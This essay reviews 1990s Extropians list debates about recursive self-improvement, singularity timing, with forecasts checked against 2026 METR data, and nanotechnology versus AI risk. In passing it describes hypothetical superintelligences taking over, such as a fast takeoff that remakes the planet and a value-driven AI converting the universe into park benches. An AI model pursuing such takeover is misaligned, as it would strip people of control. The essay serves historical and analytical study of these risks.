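The conclusion also requires that the difficulty of inventing a smarter being grow more slowly than the ability to do it. Hanson noticed this within half an hour, writing that everything depended on "how the difficulty of the task of getting smarter scales with intelligence". The difficulty might rise so fast that smarter beings would take longer to get smarter still. He claimed only that "we know far too little" to rule this out, which is much easier to defend than a prediction in either direction.

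Three days later Yudkowsky offered an argument, which he called "recursive Moore's Law", that was supposed to work however difficult the task became. Moore's Law is the observation that the power of computer chips doubles at regular intervals, which he took to be two years. If the researchers are themselves running on computers, he reasoned, computer power will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Once machines match human researchers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time computer power is infinite.

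Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that each doubling would take two subjective years. The second objection matters because later doublings might be harder. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before, researchers whose speed also doubles each time still need two calendar years per doubling, and their speed never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky had assumed that the difficulty stayed the same, so he had not shown that faster thinking would always outpace rising difficulty.

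Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the numbers. On 28 November, when he sent an eighteen-month version to the person quoted in *Fortune*, he called the arguments "totally implausible" as they stood. He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. In September 1998 he told the list that recursive Moore's Law illustrated explosive growth but was not a plausible scenario. He still argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress is "a function of how far you've already gone", and positive feedback speeds it up enormously.

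### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation makes the disagreement exact. It is an illustration, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used it in these messages:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is a mind's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent r combines the two things Hanson wanted to compare. It is higher if ability helps a lot in finding improvements, and lower if improvements quickly get harder to find. A mind with twice the ability improves twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2. The table starts with I = 1 and sets c at 0.1 a year.

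| r | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 20 years | Time taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 8.3 years, 11.7 years, then longer |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 years each |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | None: I becomes infinite at year 10 | 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years, then shorter |

All three rows contain feedback, because the mind's ability affects its rate of improvement whenever r is above zero. Clemmensen and Hanson could therefore agree about feedback and still expect very different futures. Yudkowsky's statement that progress is a function of how far you have gone is also true of every row.

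Recursive Moore's Law is the case where r is 2. In his essay, Clemmensen predicted "hyper-exponential" (faster than exponential) growth, which requires an r above 1, though he accepted that it would not literally be infinite. In September Hanson had expected uploads and AIs to bring "just a faster growth rate", which corresponds to an r of 1 with a larger c. In November he raised the possibility that smarter beings might take longer to get smarter still. This corresponds to an r below 1 if "smarter" means another doubling of ability, or below zero if it means another fixed step.

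The exponent r also determines whether a leader pulls away. Suppose one mind starts with an ability of 2, its rival starts with 1, and neither helps the other. With r at 1, the leader stays twice as able as its rival. With r at 0.5, the leader is only about 1.5 times as able after 20 years. With r at 2, the leader's ability becomes infinite at year 5, when the rival has only reached 2.

Real minds would run into physical limits long before infinity, and r might change along the way. Hanson would also have rejected the assumption that each mind improves alone. He thought progress depended on many small improvements across the whole economy, and that groups that had tried to improve in isolation had done poorly. If he was right, a mind that wanted to get ahead would still need everyone else's discoveries, and its rivals could use many of the same ones.

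### What other members thought

Hal Finney took Hanson's side on the main point. On 9 October he contrasted exponential growth with a "yeast curve", which looks exponential until the yeast approaches some limit. Computer performance was growing by 30 or 40% a year, against a few per cent for the economy, but engineers already needed the previous generation of computers to design the next. He argued that this feedback was therefore already part of the growth rate, and might be necessary just to maintain it. He also wrote that "we pick the low hanging fruit first", and that each further improvement takes more effort.

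Finney also asked whether the whole economy might start growing as fast as computers were improving. Hanson thought this unlikely before uploads or AIs existed. He explained that a product's total cost tends to fall only as fast as its slowest-falling component, so faster computers make little difference to anything whose main cost isn't computing.

After the November exchange began, Finney suggested that superintelligences might reach plateaus. He compared them to the different sizes of infinity in mathematics, where no general rule leads from one to the next and each needs a new idea. He thought being smart took more than being fast. This reminded Sandberg of Stanislaw Lem's *Golem XIV*, in which a superintelligent machine explains that minds can rise by several routes and that choosing one closes off others. If so, no single number could measure ability, and "smarter" might not always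 have a clear meaning.

William Kitchen gave the most careful reply to recursive Moore's Law. He defended Yudkowsky against Hanson's first objection, arguing that greater speed could be enough once machines were as intelligent as people. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that speed would keep doubling every two subjective years. That assumption treated designers' abilities as fixed until machines took over, but simulators, compilers and even spreadsheets had been making designers more effective for decades, and the number of designers had also grown. The two-year doubling time already reflected both changes. Kitchen thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, but he expected it to stay roughly constant after that.

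Yudkowsky later answered this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Intel's engineers use computers, he wrote, but computing speed is not what limits their work. Giving them much better or worse machines might change the eighteen-month doubling time by only a month or so. On this view, the existing feedback loop between chips and their designers is weak, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if the designers themselves ran on the chips.

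Others disputed how fast computers were improving. Michael Lorrey wrote on 18 November that they were doubling in power every eighteen months, not every two years. Twenty minutes later Leitl denied that they were doubling at all. He said memory was hardly getting faster, and recalled that a computer he had owned two generations earlier started in about a second, ready for programming.

Leitl nevertheless agreed with Clemmensen about rapid feedback. He had told Hanson in September that a loop in which intelligence raised itself was unprecedented, so comparisons were useless. Hanson answered that research feeding back into education was such a loop. Leitl conceded this but said that loop had barely changed the intelligence of individual people, whereas the new one would increase both the number of minds and the intelligence of each within weeks or months. Hanson had just mentioned, citing an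 old post by Finney, that human IQ seemed to have been rising for a century, and Leitl asked Finney to repost it.

This led Hanson to ask what intelligence was. On 27 September, in *What is Intelligence?*, Hanson (1996) suggested that it might be mostly knowledge and speed of thought. If so, minds that could alter their own hardware would get one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns as they used up the easy improvements. Two days later he explained that he expected the biggest change to come from the cheap copying of uploads, which would raise the growth rate by adding researchers even if none of them became cleverer.

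Finney repeated his point about feedback on 30 November, when Yudkowsky asked for help with a pamphlet to introduce the singularity to the public. He added that if everybody thought ten times as fast, progress might be ten times faster by the clock but no faster by their own experience. Yudkowsky replied that practically everyone on the list already knew these objections, and that he wanted comments on his outline, "NOT NOT NOT the ideas themselves". The next day Damien Sullivan pointed out that not all members accepted that anyone had yet amplified human intelligence, let alone that the process would be self-reinforcing.

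Hanson and Yudkowsky were still disagreeing about big wins in September 1998. In a message that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argued that if half a dozen great insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Since this was plainly false, he thought that AI must depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate. This is a good argument about the AI of 1998, but it leaves open whether a machine would also need years to accumulate such insights. The two men debated the question again in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the results.

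### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research, but that does not establish the value of r. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles at fairly regular intervals. If that length measures ability, steady doubling fits an r of 1. But AI companies have also been adding chips, money and staff, which could produce the same curve even if r were much lower. Evidence that AI systems were much better than human experts at choosing experiments would count against Hanson's belief that raw smarts help only a little in picking what to try. Even then, by his reasoning about the slowest-falling cost, progress would depend heavily on the parts of the research that AI speeds up least. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts great weight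 on AI speeding up AI research. Such a speed-up would show that the feedback is real, which Hanson granted in 1996. To estimate r, researchers would also need to know whether each further doubling of ability takes more work than the last, and how much of the recent growth would have happened with the same chips and staff.

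## How soon and how suddenly did members expect a singularity?

Vernor Vinge thought that machines would probably surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and that the world might then change beyond recognition within months or even days. In September 1998 Hanson asked people to assess this forecast, first in written comments and then on the list. The thirteen commenters mostly questioned whether superhuman minds would transform the world so quickly, or whether it was impossible to know anything about what came next. Few doubted that such minds would come eventually.

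Hanson chose Vinge's version because people discussing the singularity kept changing the subject. He complained on 11 September that lots of people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why. Yudkowsky answered the same day, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, that he didn't see the problem. A later message in the thread, evidently also his, said that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it. Hanson could ask about Vinge's concept, but the writer was "asking about *Earth's* Singularity."

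Bostrom did the most to clarify the argument, by pointing out that people used "singularity" for three different claims. He named them Superintelligence (minds greater than ours will exist), Verticality (progress will become extremely fast) and Unpredictability (we can't know what will come after). Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true but people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this was only a question about words, but worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

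### Superhuman minds by 2030

Vinge had opened his 1993 essay by predicting, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was confident partly because there were several ways to get there, so if one failed, another might work. Computers might become superhuman by themselves, in networks, or in close partnership with their users, and biologists might improve the human brain.

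He also relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Alexander Chislenko, a list member who designed computerised markets for ideas, distrusted that kind of evidence. He recalled that forecasters had first plotted the growth of population, then of energy use, then of space travel. Growth in population and energy use had slowed, and people had turned from space travel to computer memory and speed before it slowed too. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko also doubted that hardware was enough. If programmers could now model the mind of a small insect, a machine a million times faster would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

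Vinge, who replied to each commenter, agreed that people fixate on whatever is about to peak. But he thought computing was a special case because powerful computers had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, and energy use never did. His reply is a fair answer to the point about the giraffe, but it doesn't address the one about the insects.

Vinge himself supplied a better version of the insect objection. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible, and gave the analyst a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the most a software system can achieve grows with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Every thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in programs. Large projects would keep collapsing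 under their own complexity. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. But when he ranked the possible futures for the list on 15 September, he put failure to manage complexity second, after a very sudden takeoff.

He suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If people kept engineering their largest systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy. If they turned to unpredictable, biology-like methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. His suggestion has held up well, though the change took a little longer than he expected. Developers train today's leading AI systems on data instead of writing their rules, and often cannot predict what the systems will do.

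### Days, years or centuries

Vinge argued for suddenness by analogy with the past. He reasoned that natural selection can test a change only by trying it on living creatures, while humans can imagine the result and drop the bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected computers to run the same kind of "what if" at much higher speeds, and progress to leap again. In his essay, he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

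Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, argued on 7 September that the real disagreement was about timing. He thought almost anyone would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds, and become hard for us to imagine, given a billion years. Vinge expected this within decades, with most of the change happening within a few years. Hanson could find only one argument for this in Vinge's writing, that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

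Finney defended Vinge that evening. He thought computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, since primitive simulations are of little use. Past that threshold, they would run larger and more accurate simulations than any person could, as Deep Blue already did in chess by examining billions of positions. He added that the world's computers would probably have more total computing power than its brains within a few decades, and later thousands or millions of times more. If programs could use that power as well as people use theirs, problem-solving might increase in proportion.

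Hanson replied that even if all this were right, an economy growing as fast as computer power would double about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. The economy of the 1990s grew at a few per cent a year and took roughly two decades to double, so even Hanson's slow alternative was roughly a tenfold acceleration.

Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true, and that there had always been more good ideas than anyone could put into practice. If so, extra ideas will not speed up progress much unless something also removes the obstacles to using them.

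Vinge told the list on 16 September that he saw three broad possibilities: no singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft one. He wrote in his replies that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", and he hoped for one. One of the few truly deadly developments he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. Disappointingly, he did not explain why he thought a hard takeoff more likely, beyond repeating the analogy. The analogy gives some reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show whether that would mean an economy that doubles every two years or a world that changes over a weekend.

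Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" within the hour. He concluded that Vinge used "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were a separate matter he was unwilling to defend.

On 18 September, Yudkowsky told the list that he thought he could create a mind with superhuman technological ability within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow "between one hour and one year later". In 1999, a nineteen-year-old member described how it might happen in *Interesting Pieces of the Future*. At about four in the morning, an AI built by volunteers works out how to write better AIs than they can. Less than a day later, it has mastered nanotechnology and is "redecorating the planet on the molecular level".

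### More's surge

Max More gave the fullest alternative in his comment for Hanson. He had no doubt that people would eventually build an AI as intelligent as a human, though most people Vinge had talked to found that step the hardest to believe. More doubted what was supposed to happen after that.

More granted that engineers could make a human-level AI think faster, but as Vinge had said, a very fast dog can't play chess. A fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would have a human's limited imagination. Human scientists had not managed to raise human intelligence, and More saw no reason why an AI at the same level should do better just because it was an AI. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence "might take years or decades or even centuries".

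Even if a superintelligence did appear suddenly, More expected the rest of the world to slow it down. It would need money, and it would have to persuade or pay people, companies and machines to carry out its plans, mostly at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around them. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far each one surpassed humans. More thought the most likely source of superintelligence was a gradual merging of people with machines, which would spread widely and speed up the whole economy without a sudden jump. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote, and added that he would tighten his seatbelt in case he was wrong.

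More's argument was strong on institutions but weaker on the number of minds. He conceded that millions of fast human-level thinkers working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but argued mostly from cases with one or a few. Software is easy to copy, as Hanson had been telling the list for years in discussing uploads, so a single human-level AI might soon become many. The surge could then be very steep, even if no individual mind were much cleverer than a person. How steep would depend on the price of hardware and on how much of the work had to wait for experiments, and More estimated neither.

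Max More still held this idea in 2012, when he objected in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* that the singularity was "a little bit too 'singular'" because it assumed that many technologies would take off together at the same pace. He now thought there might be a series of surges, each of which could trail off. He returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in August 2025 under the title "The Non-Singular Singularity".

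Hanson argued like a gradualist in 1998, but he was not really one. In a 2008 article on the economics of the singularity, he wrote that he expected a break more dramatic than the arrival of farming or industry. He later called that wording a bit too bold and preferred his last draft, which said only that such a break "may" come. Vinge praised the article for avoiding "much of the distracting weirdness".

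### Whether anyone could see past it

Vinge's essay had described an "opaque wall across the future", and he liked to compare humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand humans. The commenters attacked this claim more often than any other.

Finney had examined the comparison in a July message that he reposted for the debate. A butterfly doesn't understand anything, he wrote, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world. It avoids people as it would other large animals, which is often the right thing to do. Lice and cockroaches have benefited even more from living around us. We might similarly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything they thought about. But an insect's instincts don't help a cockroach against insecticide. They also evolved over a very long history of encounters with large animals, an advantage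 that Finney did not mention and that we lack, because nobody has yet met a superhuman mind.

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison was wrong. Goldfish fail to understand us because they can't grasp anything abstract, whereas people have general language and a growing science of minds, so someone could explain a new kind of mind to them. No one person understands everything about a modern airliner, but groups of people build them. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to give him a very high probability of winning. Nielsen also expected a superintelligence to obey the same laws of physics as we do, so it presumably couldn't signal faster than light.

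Bostrom made the most far-reaching objection. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, he wrote, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not tell which of our actions would help. He thought we could know quite a lot. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. Its creators could influence its values, and it would then use its power to make the world fit those values. If its sole purpose was to make park benches, it would turn as much of the universe as it could into park benches. Under what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, the choice of values would set events on a track towards a predictable end. He allowed that people might make mistakes in choosing the values, and that some ends would be hard to picture. Even someone who knew that a superintelligence aimed to maximise pleasure, for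 example, might not know what physical arrangement would do that.

Vinge retreated considerably, admitting that he had no "killer argument" and that for five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He allowed that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. His core claim was now that the future would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances had made it, and Hanson objected to little in that. Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he agreed that people should speculate about superhuman minds, and wrote that if the takeoff was soft, doing so was "a matter of life and death".

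Michael Lorrey suggested on the list that the singularity was more like a horizon, which moves away as you approach it, because people would become more intelligent along the way and see further. Vinge answered on 19 September that it might look that way to someone who was enhanced. But he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he wasn't sure that someone who went through it would still be the same person, just as we don't usually say that an embryo has seen over a horizon when it becomes a child.

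Some members held very strong versions of Vinge's original claim. In July 1998 Hanson asked Eugene Leitl whether a forecast about 2098 made that year would be no more accurate than one made in 1898. "Essentially, yes," Leitl replied, if 2098 came after a singularity, because only the laws of physics would rule anything out. Hanson answered that a forecaster need not rule anything out, only give a higher probability to what turns out to be right. Leitl asked to see the algorithm Hanson used to get his probabilities.

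Yudkowsky mocked the whole debate in a parody of the King James Bible in which each expert sees the singularity through his own profession. Later, in a 2007 post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and argued that their strong claims tend to contradict one another. Two of Vinge's claims conflict in this way, because anyone who reads a date off a curve assumes that the future is predictable, at least up to that date.

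### The dates they gave

Members offered dates freely, though some knew the risks. In December 1996 Gregory Sullivan, in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, recommended an old article of failed forecasts to anyone who liked to put years on predictions. The article included a picture of a couple dining in a lunar colony with a lake, a zoo and a golf area. It gave no year for the colony, which Sullivan called a "good move."

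The 1995 forecasts by Drexler, Szabo and five others gave years, and Drexler ranked last when Tabarrok graded them. Drexler had expected general-purpose nanotechnology, uploads and the revival of cryonics patients by about now. In 1998, Hanson complained that Drexler held dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would arrive but had never, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, was more thorough than most. He estimated the brain's computing power, asked when hardware would match it, and then considered where the software would come from. Yudkowsky gave different dates for different events. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target and not a prediction, and he said that Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 had been exactly his own guess. In *Major Technologies*, from January 1999, he expected "a major storm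 within the next 15 years" unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI first. That June, in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future*, he put the first upload at about 2040 if progress continued at its current rate and no singularity intervened. *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED*, from October 1998, predicted that the main trends would meet around 2025, or by 2005 with one breakthrough. It also sketched 2050, with home neurosurgery kits and a thousand times human brainpower on every desk, but called the sketch ludicrous because the singularity or a catastrophe would come long before.

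| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; the event itself between 2005 and 2030 | No superintelligence by 2023; four years of the range remain |
| Drexler, 1995: general nanotechnology, uploads, revived cryonics patients | About 2026 | None exists |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Still open |
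| Broderick, 1998, reporting scientists' opinion: the singularity | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | 2020 was too early |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: the singularity | 2005, as a target | Missed |
| List message, October 1998: the main trends meet | About 2025, perhaps 2005 | AI is advancing fast; uploading and nanotechnology are not close behind |
| Yudkowsky, January 1999: a "major storm", unless AI comes first | By 2014 | Did not happen |
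| Yudkowsky, June 1999: the first upload | About 2040 | Still open |

The forecasts about AI have aged much better than those about nanotechnology and uploading. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR put this length at about an hour of a skilled person's time in March 2025, and at up to 27 hours for the best public models now, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

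A model that fails half of METR's 27-hour tasks is not a superintelligence in the list's sense, but Vinge's window looks much more reasonable than it would have ten years ago. More's 2012 complaint looks reasonable too, since one technology has advanced rapidly while the others that members expected alongside it have barely advanced. The METR figures are weaker evidence about suddenness. They show rapid, fairly regular growth over many months, as More expected, but Vinge and Yudkowsky expected abrupt growth only once machines were better than people at building machines.

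A task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over six doublings beyond METR's 27 hours. If the doubling continued at the same pace, models would be able to do such a task in the autumn of 2028. A similar calculation would have made Chislenko's son as tall as a giraffe, though Vinge could answer, as he did in 1998, that a boy's height has no plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

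## Which did members fear more, nanotechnology or AI?

Members disagreed, and the technology someone feared most was not always the one they wanted to stop. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology to wipe out humanity, so he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Den Otter thought superhuman minds were much more dangerous than nanotechnology. John Marlow, whom Yudkowsky quoted in a reply of 13 January 2001, called nanotechnology "by far the biggest risk I can see". He still strongly favoured developing it because he thought its advantages were nearly limitless. He thought an AI brighter than people might come a close second, and he opposed building one because he said it offered "only certain disaster".

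### Accidents and attacks

The best-known danger was grey goo, an accident in which a machine built to copy itself escapes and turns whatever it touches into more machines until it has consumed the living world. In November 1996 a member doubted that defensive machines could contain it.

The writer, probably Eugene Leitl, thought a few people might survive inside a ring of such machines but predicted that the "entire biosphere will be slime."

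The other danger was that somebody would build these machines as weapons, or use nanotechnology to mass-produce ordinary weapons. On 26 August 1997 Bostrom used "grey goo" for any tiny machines that destroy indiscriminately. Two days later Yudkowsky used "black goo" for machines designed to attack. Because Bostrom's usage was so broad, the phrase "grey goo" alone does not show which danger a member meant.

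Yudkowsky thought accidental goo was "overrated" because engineers could avoid it. They would not have to build a machine that could copy itself unaided. Ten machines could work together to build another, following plans broadcast to them, so one stray machine could not multiply. The machines would still reproduce, but more slowly. An attacker would have no reason to accept such limits. On 3 September, in *NANO: Lessons learned*, Yudkowsky (1997) added that anyone who had prepared for designed goo could ignore the accidental kind. Bostrom agreed the next day that accidental goo was a "relatively mild danger".

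The subject came up again in May 2000, soon after Bill Joy's article in *Wired* brought such fears to a wider public. Members were discussing *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas's paper on how machines might consume the biosphere. Charlie Stross expected most outbreaks to be accidents during experiments. He thought deliberate ones would be harder to deal with, because a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, would make its goo stealthy and efficient. Yudkowsky expected jet fighters made of diamond-like material to come first, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would have to survive those before goo became a problem.

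### Whether the first power would strike

*Hanson antiproliferation method?* (Bostrom 1997) started the longest of these discussions on 18 August 1997. Bostrom rejected the idea that everyone had a right to their own nuclear weapon. He argued that each weapon could kill more than a million people and that probably more than one owner in a million would use it, so everyone would die. He feared that nanotechnology could put similar power in many hands before anyone had settled in space.

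Yudkowsky also worried about what governments and large laboratories would do before ordinary people had nanotechnology. He expected the first "nanopower" to gain control of the world. Mark Grant replied with invented quotations from the Extropians lists of a parallel universe, where members said the same about nuclear weapons in 1937 and gunpowder in 1337. Grant argued that several groups usually develop a new weapon and end up in a balance of power. Yudkowsky answered that gunpowder could not subdue an enemy within days and that nuclear weapons do not reproduce. He thought three or four nanotechnic powers might be about as stable as the existing nuclear powers, but that more than a hundred would mean doom. A week later he lowered the limit, saying that a world with five or more such governments would be unstable.

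Carl Feynman (1997) doubted that anyone would get a sudden lead. In *Goo prophylaxis*, posted on 27 August, he explained that a machine must be stiff to assemble stiff materials, so engineers would have to work up from protein-like materials through something like Kevlar, quartz and sapphire to diamond. Each step would take "thousands of genius-years". By the time anyone had diamond weapons, other countries would have years of experience fighting the earlier kinds. Bostrom replied that a military balance need not be stable, and borrowed Drexler's example of two men pointing guns at each other's heads.

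On 3 September, Bostrom's *Goo prophylaxis: consensus* (1997) proposed four points on which members might nearly agree. One was that a nanotech power without ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating its rivals, if it could. Eric Watt Forste called this "flat-out false", citing comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Bostrom replied with Finney's point that a conqueror would take over its rivals' resources.

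That deals with raw materials but not with the rivals' knowledge. Damien Sullivan pointed out on 5 September that a laboratory which had wiped out everyone else might not know how to cure cancer or design a spaceship. He thought this especially likely if nanotechnology came before AI. Bostrom had already called the argument from lost information "completely unconvincing", without explaining why.

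### Shields, space colonies and compulsory uploading

Drexler had proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would fight hostile ones as an immune system fights germs. Sandberg thought shields were feasible because immune systems already do a fairly good job, though they use a lot of energy. He recommended having several shields, each slightly different from everyone else's.

Yudkowsky's main objection was what he called "destruction by induction". Suppose a city stands in a sea of goo, and each attack destroys equal amounts of both. The city shrinks every time, while the goo can replace its losses from the rest of the planet. Sandberg replied that it is easier to bind goo into an inert lump than to build something that eats it. Yudkowsky granted that this would favour defence, but he still worried about explosives.

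By the same reasoning, the larger side would win, so a speck of goo would lose to a world full of shields, just as a lone city would lose to a world full of goo. Yudkowsky therefore wanted shields everywhere, including the Earth's molten core if necessary, before any goo could spread. Finney expected laboratories to start working on shields almost immediately, and hoped that deploying them early would give people "a fighting chance". But he thought the laboratories would probably have to create destructive goo to develop the shields.

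Sullivan thought the comparison with the sea was misleading, because goo is mindless and cities are full of people who can improve their defences. In one of his scenarios, "concrete moats and waterhoses" held back the goo in the meantime. He also expected the first machines to be nearly pure carbon and therefore flammable.

Others wanted to leave Earth. In *NANO: Space phase*, on 28 August 1997, Yudkowsky imagined Drexler developing nanotechnology in a hidden laboratory, disabling all nuclear weapons, and putting every city into a space colony. Only then does Drexler give everyone the technology and abdicate. The colonies are at least 100,000 miles apart, so goo has to cross empty space in small amounts. Yudkowsky admitted that the colonies might attack one another, and he did not know how one person could do all this.

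He had summed up the policy earlier that day in *NANO: Directive of Evacuation*, where he said nobody should release nanotechnology until everyone who wanted to leave Earth had gone. He called this "very Libertarian". In the same message he suggested cutting the Earth's crust into sections and lifting them all into orbit, though he conceded this "may violate property rights".

Bostrom proposed instead that everyone upload into a virtual world whose physics made mass murder impossible. Outside it, machines would do only what the majority had approved. Den Otter asked whether people who refused would be forced to upload, and Bostrom answered, "Yes." Den Otter preferred that small groups move about a million light years apart. Bostrom replied that they would need temporary accommodation for the next million years. Finney doubted that the first people with nanotechnology would be confident or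 arrogant enough to carry out either evacuation or compulsory uploading.

### Who could be trusted with control

Bostrom had suggested a world government when he opened the discussion. Clemmensen replied within hours that nuclear weapons need large facilities that are hard to hide, but nanotechnic weapons might not need them. He thought only surveillance of the entire population could stop such weapons, and that even this might fail. Sandberg expected such an effort to produce a growing police state that might still fail.

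Libertarians objected that controlling nanotechnology would arm the wrong people. Grant had argued in January 1997 that governments had killed far more people that century than private murderers had, so they were the last organisations that should have nanotechnology. He asked whether Russia would have hesitated to use it against the Chechen rebels. In August YakWaxx argued that if one person in a million was a maniac, a million others could work on defences against that person. This is reassuring only if defence is not much harder than attack, which was the point Yudkowsky and Sandberg were disputing.

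On 2 September 1999, Yudkowsky argued that the libertarian answer failed. People who keep the means of violence can normally gang up on anyone who starts using it, he wrote, but with nanotechnology the first person to use force might wipe out everyone who could retaliate. He wanted Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, to conquer the world as soon as it had the technology. Mark, who used the same address as Grant, complained about "control freaks" and said the software for nanotechnology machines would take a long time to develop.

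Yudkowsky feared a slow arrival of nanotechnology, which Feynman and Mark found reassuring. He thought a company that suddenly had the full technology could stop it from spreading, whereas slow progress would lead to an arms race. He also opposed trying to ban research in advance. The day before, in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, he had warned that a ban might result in Iraq getting nanotechnology instead of the United States.

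### The argument for building AI first

In November 1996 Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as a minor event on the way to superintelligence. His letter to the person quoted in *Fortune* had the subject "Nanotechnology: Just the beginning". He wrote that the world of *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society full of nanotechnology, was "really quite unlikely", because minds smarter than ours would arrive before nanotechnology became so familiar. He was predicting the order of events, and did not warn what would happen if he was wrong.

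Two years later, the order had become his main reason for hurrying. In an undated message, probably from late 1998, Brown quotes him as wanting AI quickly "to beat the nanotechnologists". Brown was less worried. He expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more parts than a space shuttle, so he thought no group would get far ahead.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. According to estimates den Otter quotes, the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, but a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. With the best luck, AI would come in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005.

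His clearest statement of the argument was his January 2001 reply to Marlow:

1. Every way of developing nanotechnology that he could imagine ended in a short war.
2. A Friendly AI, his term for one that is reliably benevolent, would make nanotechnology easier to handle.
3. Nanotechnology would not make AI safer. It would provide computers so powerful that people could create an AI by brute force, without understanding it.

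He then calculated humanity's chance of survival by multiplying three probabilities: that AI comes first, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI makes it friendly. The calculation assumes that humanity has no chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on that assumption. It combines his last two probabilities into one, the chance that AI turns out friendly, and assumes that survivors of a nanotechnic war would later have the same chance of a friendly AI.

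| Plan | Chance AI comes first | Chance AI is friendly | Survival if the war is always fatal | Survival if half of such wars are survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Hurried | 70% | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |

Hurrying is the better plan if the war would kill everyone, but not if people have an even chance of surviving it. Someone who shared Finney's hopes for shields would therefore have less reason to hurry, even if they agreed with Yudkowsky about everything else.

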